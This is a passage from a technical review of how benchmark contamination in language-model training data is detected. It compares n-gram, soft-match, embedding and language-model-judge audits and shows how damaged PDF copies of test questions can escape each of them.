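| Token match | 36 |
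| Token extend | 33 |
| Longest match | 54 |

Longest match was the only rule to detect a significant gain on MBPP and on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. It did worse than the other rules on HellaSwag, where models choose the best ending for a passage. The researchers suspect that on such tests even unrelated fragments can make the right ending seem more probable.

An n of 8 worked best in almost every case. With the largest Llama model and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9% of items had a matching 8-gram but only 33.8% had a matching 10-gram. The model seemed to benefit from the items that the 10-gram check missed. A single occurrence in the training data was enough to count as a match. Requiring five or more occurrences either missed useful items or made no difference.

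With these settings, the estimated gains were larger than most model developers had reported. For the biggest Llama model, the gains were about 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

The best cut-offs for longest match were surprisingly low. On GSM8K, a longest match covering just 10% to 12% of an item was enough to count it as contaminated. A cut-off this low also happens to help detect damaged copies. Ten uninterrupted words are 18% of the tank question, so it would probably flag the copy with a line number after every ten words, while a cut-off of 80% would not.

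But matches this short probably don't all come from copies of the question. The longest match for one GSM8K problem, about assembling toy cars and motorcycles, was little more than "cars and 73 motorcycles". Only the two larger of the four Llama models solved the problem. Singh and colleagues think a false positive is unlikely here, though they admit that one item can't settle it. They also found matches, such as "a mosaic with chips of", that had no apparent benefit, so they prefer to set a separate cut-off for each model and benchmark.

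Allowing five mismatches instead of none changed the scores of individual items but barely changed their ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.978. The researchers think the tolerance had little effect because their program allowed token substitutions but not insertions or deletions. Many extraction faults are insertions, so a more flexible matcher could still help. A misread word can also add tokens if the tokeniser splits it into more pieces than the original.

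ConTAM's main weakness is that it relies on a correlation. Questions in everyday language may be easier and also more likely to share phrases with web pages, which would produce a gain without any contamination. Choosing the cut-off with the largest effect makes it more likely that such a gain will be mistaken for contamination. The method also treats a match that brings no benefit as a false positive. This is reasonable for correcting a score, but not for auditing whether the question was in the training data. Magar and Schwartz showed that a model can memorise a test item without gaining from it.

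Meta followed much of this advice for Llama 3, using 8-grams and a separate cut-off for each benchmark, but it scored items by the share of their tokens in any match, not by the longest match. This difference may explain its trouble with MMLU and HumanEval, where the ConTAM study found a significant gain for all seven models using longest match.

Later developers have adopted the 8-gram more often than the rest of the method. *MeditronFO*, *K2-Horizon* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* all use it to find candidates, but the last two papers apply the same numerical cut-offs to every benchmark.

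ConTAM also called for experiments that remove the contaminated text and retrain the model, to show whether contamination causes higher scores. *MultiSynt/MT* reports one such comparison, between models trained on English data with and without the documents that an n-gram check had flagged. The two models' scores stayed close throughout training, and neither was consistently ahead. This suggests that the flagged documents did little to raise the scores. The comparison does not measure the effect of damaged copies that the check missed, because they would have been in both sets of training data.

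## What n-gram audits of web crawls and arXiv text have found

Published audits have found between 0 and 40% of a benchmark in a training corpus. The figures vary partly because the benchmarks and corpora differ, and partly because auditors used different matching rules and searched different amounts of text. Auditors rarely know how many copies they missed, so a low figure is harder to interpret than a high one.

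### Web crawls

Xu and colleagues ran the largest search, covering 46 terabytes of text from the Pile, the main DataComp-LM corpus (DCLM-baseline) and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025. They used an FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array that takes up 44% as much space as the text. Building it took 50 days on one machine.

They looked for test items from 24 benchmarks, with at most 1,000 items from each. From every item they took all the 50-character strings that begin at the start of a word, and calculated

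η = strings that occur anywhere in the corpus / all strings from the item

Llama 2's cut-offs of 20% and 80% then divide the items into "clean", "suspicious" and "dirty". The search used the question without its answer or, in reading tests, the passage. These are some of the percentages of dirty items:

| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | January 2025 crawl | February 2025 crawl |
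|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 2.01 |

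The SQuAD figures look the worst but are probably the least serious, because the passages come from Wikipedia and, as with DROP, the model reads them during the test anyway. The 27.7% for MMLU is more worrying because those matches are with the questions themselves.

Xu and colleagues conclude that new benchmarks gradually leak into newer corpora. They found none of GPQA's 448 questions in the two older corpora, four in the January 2025 crawl and nine in the February crawl. But GPQA came out in 2023, so the older corpora could hardly have contained it. The two crawls are also only a month apart, and the figure for GSM8K fell from 5.5% to 0.8% between them. Differences between single crawls may depend mostly on which pages the crawler happened to visit.

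The researchers also had a language model judge whether the answer appeared near each dirty question. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty items came with the correct answer in the benchmark's own form and 10.9% came with no answer. In the January 2025 crawl, the figures were 58% and 30.2%. The language model was given only 400 characters on either side of one matching string, so it would have classed a question as unanswered if extraction had flattened a table and moved the answers to the end.

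At least one leak came from a research paper on arXiv, which printed the hawk question in a table illustrating its method, much as the tank paper does in its appendix. The researchers traced a GPQA question to a blog post that had quoted it with permission. Most of the GSM8K matches came from a dataset on Hugging Face that pairs the questions with deliberately wrong solutions. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public web page, continues to track such matches and lets anyone submit a benchmark for checking.

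The hawk question was an easy case for an exact search, because the Pile took its arXiv papers from LaTeX source. Text from PDFs is harder to match exactly. The tank question contains 46 strings of 50 characters, and the next table shows how many of them remain intact after the faults described earlier.

| Copy of the tank question | Strings found, of 46 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running header after "How many minutes" | 38 (83%) | Dirty |
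| "Tauk" for "tank" and 284 for 234 | 36 (78%) | Suspicious |
| File cut off after "The tank holds" | 32 (70%) | Suspicious |
| "Fi" lost from four words | 20 (43%) | Suspicious |
| Line number after every ten words | 12 (26%) | Suspicious |
| Another column's text after every seven words | 0 | Clean |

Two misread characters are enough to take the question out of the dirty category, and so out of the percentages above. Line breaks could be worse, because the index stores the text as raw bytes, in which a line break does not match a space. If an extraction tool kept the line breaks of a table column less than 50 characters wide, every string would contain one, and the search would find nothing even if every word was correct.

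Several damaged copies partly make up for this, because a string counts if it occurs anywhere in the corpus. The cut-off copy or the copy with lost letters alone would make the question only suspicious, but together they contain 43 of the 46 strings (93%), so a corpus with both would make it dirty.

Some of the suspicious items may therefore be damaged copies, but stock phrases are a more likely explanation for most of them. In the January 2025 crawl, 188 of 880 LiveCodeBench programming problems were suspicious and none were dirty. Such problems tend to describe their input and output in similar words. Xu and colleagues sorted only the dirty items by type, so the share of real copies among the suspicious ones is unknown.

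### Samples and filtered training data

Searching only part of a corpus gives much lower figures. Kim and colleagues looked for 13-grams from 12 benchmarks in samples of up to a million documents from each of four web corpora. They found a match for 0.64% of MMLU items in DCLM, where Xu and colleagues classed 27.7% as dirty. For ARC-Easy, another set of school science questions, the figures were 0.02% and 32.3%. Kim and colleagues counted an item if a single 13-gram matched, which is a looser rule for items of ordinary length, so the difference must come mainly from the sampling. If an item has k copies in a corpus and the auditor searches a random fraction f of the documents, the chance of including at least one copy is

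1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If an audit samples one document in a thousand, it has about a 0.3% chance of including a question that appears in three documents. It will therefore almost always miss a question that appears only in a few versions of a paper, though it can detect one that hundreds of quiz sites have copied.

*K2-Horizon* reports a search of all the training data for the K2 Team's models. The team compared the data with 208 benchmarks and removed matches for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. It deleted 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches, where a match is one benchmark item in one document. Another 8,462 documents were still awaiting removal when the team compiled these figures. The share of contaminated documents was small, at 0.026% in the worst dataset and 0.01% or less in 35 of the 37 datasets with any match.

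| Benchmark | Matches | Documents removed | Matches per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 117,227 | 66,296 | 1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49,468 | 32,728 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | 5,218 | 966 | 5.4 |
| Codeforces | 3,826 | 3,730 | 1.0 |
| MATH-500 | 1,619 | 1,462 | 1.1 |
| Causal judgement, from BIG-Bench Hard | 565 | 32 | 17.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0 | 0 | – |

The last column is a simple division and gives a rough idea of where the matches came from. A document with 18 items from one test is more likely to be a piece of the benchmark file than a paper quoting a sample. A paper would typically produce one match, but so would a web page about a single problem. The K2 Team doesn't report how many of the documents were papers. About two thirds of the documents came from four datasets: two of web text, one of public instruction data, and one of synthetic texts about data science.

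The zero result for GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, may mean that the K2 data is cleaner than the raw crawls, or that the remaining copies scored below the team's cut-off of 0.85. The team acknowledges that its search won't find paraphrased or translated items, but doesn't estimate how many damaged items it missed.

Synthetic text can also be contaminated if the model that generates it has memorised a benchmark. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a corpus of 159.6 million synthetic documents on science and mathematics. Its developers used the same tool as the Olmo team and confirmed contamination in 17 documents, where the model had repeated GSM8K or MMLU questions word for word. The tool also reported 190 matches with SQuAD, but the developers read them and found that all were false.

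### An audit of questions written from arXiv papers

*WirelessMathBench-XL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) is the closest study to the case of the tank paper. Its benchmark has 4,027 mathematical problems based on 836 arXiv papers about wireless communication. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, extracted the equations, variables and assumptions from each paper's LaTeX source. The researchers then generated problems that hide part or all of an equation. Each problem therefore shares its source paper's mathematics, but not necessarily its wording.

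Li and colleagues indexed the benchmark, whereas most auditors index the corpus and look up the benchmark in it. They converted the problems to lower case, removed LaTeX commands and extra spaces, and stored about 311,000 different 13-grams. They then checked 12.9 billion 13-grams from RedPajama's arXiv papers against this list and counted the matches for each problem. Because the list is small, the whole audit needs only about 6 gigabytes of memory on one workstation. A company could run it on private training data without showing the data to anyone.

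The researchers chose 13-grams because that is common practice, and afterwards used the dates of the papers to see how often different lengths match by chance. The RedPajama snapshot ends in March 2023, so it cannot contain a paper from April 2023 or later. If a problem from a later paper has a match, the match must come from some other document, usually because both use a common phrase or piece of notation. The rates for the 800 test problems were:

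| n | Flagged, source paper after the snapshot | Flagged, source paper before the snapshot | No match, all test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64.5% | 74.9% | 33.0% |
| 10 | 23.6% | 29.2% | 75.0% |
| 12 | 6.8% | 7.2% | 93.1% |
| 13 | 3.1% | 5.6% | 96.2% |
| 15 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 98.8% |

A single matching 8-gram is almost useless as evidence of contamination here, because the problems are long, with about 127 13-grams each, and technical papers reuse a lot of notation. In the ConTAM study of general benchmarks, by contrast, 8-grams worked best. Even the most heavily matched problem, with 159 hits in 75 documents, shared only a standard definition of a graph, and its source paper was written after the snapshot.

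With 13-grams, 95.7% of all the problems had no match. This is weak evidence against contamination, because 551 of the 836 papers date from 2024 or 2025 and could not have been in the snapshot. Comparing the earlier papers with the later ones is more informative. The percentages in the table fit 195 test problems from earlier papers, with 11 flagged, and 605 from later papers, with 19 flagged. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

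So either few of the earlier papers are in RedPajama, or the audit misses most of the problems whose source papers are there. The second seems much more likely, since the snapshot has 1.56 million records, most of arXiv at the time. The search presumably does find shared wording, as it is designed to, but a problem with no match could still come from a paper that the model was trained on many times.

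Li and colleagues also compared each model's score on all 800 test problems with its score on the 770 that had no match. No score moved by as much as one percentage point. For the strongest models, this was bound to happen. If a share f of the problems is flagged and a model gets a share a of the others right, the flagged problems can raise its score by at most

f × (1 − a)

Here f is 30/800, or 3.75%, and the five leading models got between 86.5% and 91.7% of the unflagged problems right. The largest possible increase was therefore between 0.31 and 0.51 percentage points. The researchers say this only sets an upper limit on the effect of the matches they found and is too weak to test for contamination.

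One audit was meant to cover three collections of arXiv papers, but two of them, in the Dolma and ProofPile-2 corpora, turned out to be repackaged copies of the third, RedPajama's. The web addresses of Dolma's files matched RedPajama's list one for one. ProofPile-2 had the same papers in the same order as RedPajama, and searches of the two gave the same number of hits for every problem. Matching results from all three collections would have looked like strong confirmation, even though they came from the same set of papers.

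The audit does not cover paraphrases, text that contains only the answer, private corpora, or data used in later stages of training. It also leaves out other versions of the papers, which may be the most important gap for benchmarks of this kind. RedPajama has the LaTeX text, but a model's developers may also have used the publisher's PDF or a copy from a university archive. The same program would probably find even less in text extracted from PDFs, because it removes LaTeX commands from both texts it compares but can't reorder equation symbols that extraction has scrambled.

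Shorter questions are also harder to audit because they offer fewer chances of a match. Li and colleagues found no matches when they ran the audit on an earlier benchmark of 587 wireless problems. Those problems have only about twenty-nine 13-grams each, so the researchers do not treat the result as proof that the benchmark is clean.

### Measuring what an audit misses

An auditor could measure the miss rate by planting copies whose location is known:

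1. Choose benchmark items that are not already in the corpus.
2. Print them in papers with ordinary layouts, such as two columns, appendix tables and numbered lines.
3. Run the PDFs through the extraction tools that dataset builders use, and add the resulting text to the corpus.
4. Run the audit and count the planted copies that it fails to flag, separately for each tool and layout.

The miss rate is the number of unflagged copies divided by the number planted. The auditor should also search for items that nobody planted, to measure false positives. If an audit finds all of n planted copies, the true miss rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), so it takes 300 copies to show that the rate is under 1%.

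A test item that seems new may already be in the corpus in another form. For *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues removed training documents that overlapped heavily with their longer planted texts. For texts of more than 40 tokens, they searched for runs half as long as the text, starting at every quarter of its length. Short test questions matched too many documents to remove them all, so they instead dropped any question that appeared word for word in the corpus. These searches would miss a badly damaged copy, but writing new questions for the test would avoid this.

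A known miss rate would make other audits easier to interpret. If an audit misses 60% of contaminated items and correctly flags 40, the true number is probably about 100. The miss rate for items can be lower than the miss rate for copies, since an auditor needs to find only one copy of each item. If an audit misses 60% of copies and an item has three independent copies, the chance of missing all three is 0.6³, or about 22%. Copies made from the same PDF with the same tool would not be independent, because they would have the same damage.

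No published study seems to have planted copies with real extraction damage. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* comes closest. Its developers altered every question from GPQA and Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents, in 13 ways and at four strengths. Exact overlap alone found about a quarter of the altered questions, but these included paraphrases, which an exact search has little chance of finding, so the figure is not the rate for damaged copies. When the developers combined three kinds of matching, they found 88.5% of the questions with random character errors from one benchmark and 84.8% from the other. They found almost all the questions embedded unchanged in longer text, which is encouraging for detecting questions quoted in papers. But random character errors resemble a bad scan more than the layout faults that seem to cause most of the damage in modern papers.

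*OpenThoughts* (2025), on training data for reasoning models, describes a similar test with a much better result. The developers planted 3,092 exact and altered questions from three benchmarks, and their final method missed only 12 (0.4%). It also removed 1.4% of the clean samples. However, they had used planted questions to tune the method, so it might do worse on new kinds of damage. One of its two measures depends on the number of characters that must be inserted or deleted to turn the training sample into the test question. This works when the sample is itself a question. But in the measure's usual form, a 40,000-character paper containing the whole tank question would have a similarity of under 2%, so only the other measure, which uses n-grams, could detect it.

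Another approach is to have people check the matches. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, studied 16 collections of mathematics problems used for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a program checks the model's answers. Two reviewers judged 594 pairs of training and benchmark problems without knowing which pairs any rule had flagged. On collections held out for the final test, exact matching found only 7% of the confirmed contamination. Adding a rule based on 13-grams and MinHash raised this to 30%, but about three in ten of the flagged pairs were then false positives.

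Even these figures may be too favourable. The reviewers saw only pairs that at least one automatic method had already proposed, so they never counted copies that every method missed. Many of the confirmed pairs were reworded problems, so the results are also a poor guide to text with extraction damage.

Auditors may be able to test damaged papers with less work, and without planting any text. The collection that Khan and colleagues used to test deduplication already has a web version and a PDF extraction of each article. An auditor could take short passages from the web versions, treat them as benchmark questions, and search for them in the PDF text. Some failed matches would reflect real differences between the two versions, but the damage would come from the same tools and page layouts that produce actual training data.

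## Approximate and embedding search for altered benchmark items

A few well-placed changes can hide a copy from an exact search, but other methods allow for some differences. Soft matching looks for passages with nearly the same words as the benchmark question, and embedding search looks for passages with a similar meaning. An auditor can also use a language model to judge whether the question and a training passage match.

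Researchers built most of these methods to find paraphrases, which keep the meaning of a text but change its words. Damaged copies are a different problem because extraction keeps most of the words but misspells some, drops others, or mixes in text from elsewhere on the page.

### Rephrased test questions

The work on paraphrases goes back mainly to Yang, Chiang and colleagues' *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). They used a language model to reword the questions in three benchmarks, then fine-tuned other models on the reworded versions. Llama 2 13B's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. CodeLlama 13B's score rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval.

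A search for shared 10-grams found none of the reworded questions, partly because the rewording procedure checked each new version for overlap with the original and tried again if it found any. The experiment therefore shows that paraphrases can escape an n-gram check, but not how often they do. The exposure was also extreme, since the MMLU models went through the reworded test set 16 times.

Yang and colleagues then searched real datasets, using embeddings to find candidates and GPT-4 to judge them. They found 14 rephrased HumanEval tasks (8.5% of the benchmark) in a 16-gigabyte sample of RedPajama's code and 21 (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 synthetic examples.

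### Edit distance and soft matching

Edit distance suits damaged text better than it suits paraphrases. The auditor counts the character changes between the question and the stretch of the paper that fits it best, not the whole paper. The tank question has 322 characters, and its damaged copies differ from it as follows:

| Copy of the tank question | Characters to change | Share of the question's length |
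|---|---|---|
| "Tauk" for "tank" and 284 for 234 | 2 | 0.6% |
| "Fi" lost from four words | 8 | 2.5% |
| Running header after "How many minutes" | 18 | 6% |
| Line number after every ten words | 20 | 6% |
| File cut off after "The tank holds" | 88 | 27% |
| Another column's text after every seven words | About 285 | About 90% |

A cut-off of 10% would catch the first four copies, including the one with line numbers, which has no intact 13-gram. It would also flag a different problem with the same wording but new numbers.

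The standard way to calculate edit distance compares every character of the question with every character of the text. For this one question and the 46 terabytes that Xu and colleagues searched, that would take about 15 quadrillion comparisons. Edit distance is therefore practical mainly for checking candidates that a faster method has already found.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster search that allows changed words. The search represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. To search for "olympics gold medal", the program first lists the words similar to "olympics" that occur in the corpus. It then extends each with words similar to "gold", drops every phrase that the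 corpus doesn't contain, and repeats the process for "medal". Dropping phrases early keeps the number of combinations manageable.

If cᵢ is the cosine similarity between the i-th word of the query and the i-th word of the match, the score is

similarity = 1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1−cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000

When only one word differs, the score is that word's cosine similarity. For "bronze medals", the two similarities are 0.63 and 0.85, and the score is 0.62. Each inserted or missing word multiplies the score by a factor below 1. This factor is close to 1 for words like "the" and much lower for informative words.

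On FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of soft searches took less than 0.28 seconds. The index took 54 hours to build and fills 21.6 terabytes.

Yoneda and colleagues used the program to look for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks in FineWeb-Edu. They split each question into overlapping strings of ten tokens, counted a string as found if its best match scored at least 0.6, and called the question dirty if at least 80% of its strings were found. Exact search flagged 338 questions (13.2%), and soft search added 36 (1.4%). The researchers read all 36 additional cases and sorted them into three groups:

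| Researchers' label | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic contamination | 18 | A question about going from national income to GDP, with a comma added |
| Template leakage | 11 | "The sum of two numbers is 25" became "The sum of two numbers is 139" |
| False positive | 7 | A question about a matrix matched a passage about sorting lists |

Many of the 18 cases labelled semantic have little to do with meaning. In at least six, the matched text differed from the question only in punctuation, so an exact search that ignores punctuation, like GPT-3's, would have found them too. The researchers also seem to have been generous in at least one case, where they counted a question about the ethics of excavating human remains as contaminated because a passage about Kennewick Man, a prehistoric skeleton, named the same law. The true gain over a well-normalised exact search is therefore probably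 below 1.4%, at least on this corpus of filtered web pages.

The program allows insertions and deletions but penalises them heavily. Under the published settings, one extra word in a ten-token string lowers the score to about 0.61 if it is the 50th least informative word, and further if it is more informative. An extra comma would keep the string above the 0.6 threshold, but a line number such as 415 would almost certainly take it below. Most strings in the copy with line numbers would contain one, so the audit would not label the question dirty.

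Misspellings are also a problem, because the score depends on how similarly words are used, not how they are spelled. The search would probably accept "six" for "five", which changes the answer, and reject "tauk" for "tank", which doesn't. The tank question has 60 tokens including punctuation, which make 51 overlapping ten-token strings. One unrecognised word in the middle would break ten of them and leave 80.4% matching, barely enough for the question to count as dirty. A second one elsewhere would normally bring the match below the threshold.

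### Embedding search

An embedding is a vector that represents a whole passage instead of a single word. The auditor splits the training text into chunks, uses a neural network to calculate an embedding for each chunk and each benchmark question, and looks for pairs with a high cosine similarity. Word order matters less than in the methods above because the comparison uses a single vector for each passage.

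Embedding search requires running every chunk of text through a neural network, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) calls this computation prohibitive for large datasets. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, embedded only 1% of the pretraining data for *Olmo 3* because of their budget.

Chunk size matters for papers because an embedding of a whole paper would hardly reflect one question in an appendix. The check in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* uses 512-byte windows that start every 256 bytes, and keeps the highest similarity between any two windows. Its developers applied it to prompts for the later stages of training, but the same windows would work for papers. The tank question would fit entirely inside one window about three times in four, and otherwise at least 89% of it would fit in one. The rest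 of the window would hold neighbouring text, which could lower the similarity.

Choosing a threshold is harder. Yang and colleagues found that 0.8 suited abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions. They also tested several methods on 100 reworded and 100 random pairs from each of three MMLU subjects. The F1 scores below reach 1 if a method finds every reworded pair and flags no others.

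| Method | Algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-grams | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from an English model, threshold 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| Embeddings from a multilingual model, threshold 0.5 | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| Embeddings, then a language-model judge | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The English model's scores fell to between 0 and 0.179 on questions translated into Chinese. A multilingual model did well on them, so an auditor looking for translated papers needs an embedding model trained on both languages.

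There is less evidence about damaged text, and it does not favour embeddings. *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024) reports tests of programs that search documents for passages that help answer a question. As recognition errors went from mild to severe, performance fell by nearly half for most of the programs tested. The embedding model BGE-M3 declined consistently, as did BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) summarises other studies in which scanning errors made retrieval worse. However, finding a passage that answers a question is harder than finding a copy of the question, so embeddings may cope better with damage in a contamination check.

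*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* is closer to the problem of damaged copies. One of the neural methods that did well in that study was an embedding model trained to recognise noisy copies of news articles. An ordinary embedding model, designed to compare meanings, did worse. The contamination checks described here use ordinary models, so they may not detect damaged copies as well as a specially trained model would.

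No published study seems to have tested embeddings on interleaved columns. If a chunk mixes the tank question with lines from the next column, its embedding would reflect both, so its similarity to the question would probably fall. An embedding search might still return the chunk as a candidate, which an n-gram search could not do, but this is a guess.

### Language models as judges

A language model can compare a question with a training passage in more detail than a similarity score can, but it is far too slow to compare every pair. The 468 Codeforces test problems and the 2 million examples in one of the *Olmo 3* fine-tuning datasets form over 900 million pairs.

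Auditors use embeddings to choose which pairs of items a language model should check. *TRACER* (2026), which covers programming tasks, sets two similarity thresholds. Pairs above the upper threshold count as duplicates, pairs below the lower one count as unrelated, and only those in between go to a language model. Two problems with the same wording but different numbers could score above the upper threshold and count as duplicates with no further check.

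Others judge a fixed number of candidates. For some datasets, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the closest training example for each test item. This is enough to detect that an item has leaked, but not to remove every copy of it. If a corpus holds one clean copy of the tank question and four damaged ones, the clean copy will probably rank first and the others will stay in the data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a higher limit, with the 20 best candidates per question plus the two best on each separate measure.

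A capable language model could probably recognise the tank question despite lost letters, line numbers or even a second column, if it receives the relevant passage and its instructions don't exclude damaged text. In the Nemotron check, the judge receives at most 8,000 characters of each text, taken from the beginning and the end, so it would miss a question in the middle of a long paper. The prompt that Spiesberger and colleagues used for Codeforces problems tells the judge to mark fragmentary text as unrelated unless it copies part of the problem word for word. A truncated copy would therefore count as an exact match, but a scrambled one might not count at all.

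False positives become a bigger problem as duplicates become rarer. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a small model to replace the expensive judge for Codeforces. It found 107 of 128 duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of 384 other pairs. That is very good when a quarter of the pairs are duplicates, as in this set, but if only one pair in 1,000 were a duplicate, the same error rates would produce about nine false matches for every real one.

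### Semantic duplicates in the data for *Olmo 3*

Spiesberger and colleagues have made the largest search of this kind in an open model's training data. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same content as a test item but different wording. They screened all the fine-tuning data for the instruction-following version of *Olmo 3* and a 1% sample of the pretraining and midtraining data. They ranked the texts by embedding similarity, then had Gemini 3 Flash judge the closest ones.

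| Benchmark | Test items with a duplicate | Kind of duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 100% | Semantic |
| Codeforces (competition programming) | 76% | Semantic |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | At least 49.5% | Exact |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | None found | – |

The exact ZebraLogic copies were in the data for reinforcement learning and covered at least 70% of the larger puzzles.

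The two highest figures depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. A pair counted if the training problem gave significant algorithmic insight into a major part of the test problem. In 63.2% of the confirmed Codeforces pairs, the problem statements were different but the same algorithm would solve both. The same was true of 42.9% of the sampled MBPP pairs, and in another 22.6% the training problem was more general. MBPP tasks are also very simple, such as calculating the volume of a sphere, so any large collection of code is likely to contain equivalents. Nearly word-for-word pairs, which are the closest to the altered copies that come from papers, made up only 2.2% of the MBPP pairs, compared with 15.3% for Codeforces.

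The judge also mislabelled unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates 4.5% of the time when the researchers had it label the same pairs repeatedly. With many candidates per task, errors at that rate would give almost every task at least one false match. But the single closest training text was a duplicate for 90% of the tasks, so false matches cannot explain most of the result. For Codeforces, the judge's errors were mainly missed duplicates.

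To measure the effect on scores, the researchers fine-tuned *Olmo 3* on versions of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves. They generated new murder mysteries from the original clues, sometimes after changing clues that didn't affect the solution. For MBPP they wrote alternative solutions, and for ZebraLogic they reworded the puzzles or changed them in other ways. The table gives accuracy on the training half, followed by accuracy on the other half where the two differ.

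| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | MBPP | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 46.4% | 36.9% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% / 87.3% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 48.4% / 43.4% |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5% / 87.9% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 39.2% / 36.2% |
| Similar training texts that were not duplicates | 68.6% | 48.8% | 22.9% |

The MuSR figures are for mysteries with all the irrelevant clues changed, and the ZebraLogic figures are for reworded puzzles. The largest gain, about 22 percentage points, was on MuSR questions whose duplicates the model had not trained on. Scores on True Detective, another set of mysteries, stayed about the same. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, because the model improved on the benchmark but not on a related task. MBPP was an exception, because training on its semantic duplicates also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%.

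Part of the MuSR gain probably came from training on reasoning written by stronger models. In another version of the experiment, *Olmo 3* reached about 86% to 87% with reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, but only 81% to 83% with reasoning from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. True Detective is also a poor control, because *Olmo 3* scores close to chance on it.

The researchers also tried a more realistic amount of contamination. They estimated that about four in every 10,000 fine-tuning examples duplicate any given MBPP task, and added MuSR duplicates at that rate. With 125 mysteries, this meant replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 mysteries was:

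| Model | No duplicates | Exact copies | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 65.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 75.0% | 74.7% |

All three gains from semantic duplicates are statistically significant, but Olmo's gain appeared only after the fifth pass, and part of it came from a drop in the uncontaminated model's score. The contamination rate is realistic for MBPP but hypothetical for MuSR, because the search found no duplicates of its mysteries.

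Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that soft contamination makes benchmark gains hard to interpret, and that the gains are real but partly shallow. This seems fair for material used in fine-tuning. Soft contamination may matter less for papers, most of which enter during pretraining. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports that models can forget even 144 repetitions of a test item if they train on more than five times the data a standard formula recommends for their size.

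The search also provides very little evidence of how often papers quote benchmark questions, because a 1% sample of the pretraining data would miss most questions that appear in only a few papers.

### Whether a similar problem counts as contamination

Many developers remove only copies of the actual test item. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a filter for writing tasks that ignores shared templates. If a prompt is not an exact match, the filter removes it only if it also shares a specific detail, such as a name or a quoted title. It removed 27 of 12,999 training prompts. The existing rule that Xin evaluated is slightly broader. It flags a training problem that is the same as the test problem or includes it, but not one that a judge has labelled a variant.

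One argument for the narrow definition is that people also learn by practising on similar problems. Benchmarks often come with training questions for this purpose, and Yang and colleagues found that 79 questions in MATH's training set were rephrased test questions. Some developers might also reasonably want their models to practise every common kind of task. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this point but reply that a high score then no longer shows how well a model handles unfamiliar problems.

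In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) propose counting a model as contaminated if it has gained knowledge of the test that doesn't generalise, whether from the original questions, a paraphrase or a translation. In their experiments, training on translated test questions raised English scores, and the usual memorisation tests didn't detect the contamination. Their definition is closer to what benchmark users care about, but nobody can apply it by searching a corpus, and developers have to decide what to delete before they know what the model will learn from it.

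Problems that differ only in their numbers are the hardest to classify. Yang and colleagues found such a pair across GSM8K's training and test sets and left open how to classify it. Yoneda and colleagues counted "What is 123 / 8?" as leaked because a web page included a question about the value of 163/4. But they called it a false positive when a question about the greatest common divisor of 25 and 55 matched a passage about 30 and 56.

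A damaged copy of a test question is contamination under even the narrow definition, but an auditor may be unable to tell that it is a copy. If a scanning error changes the tank's capacity from 234 to 284 litres, the damaged question looks exactly like a new problem made from the same template. The surrounding text may show that it is a copy, for example by naming the benchmark or giving an answer of 27, which is wrong for a 284-litre tank.

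## Canary strings and blocklists when copies circulate

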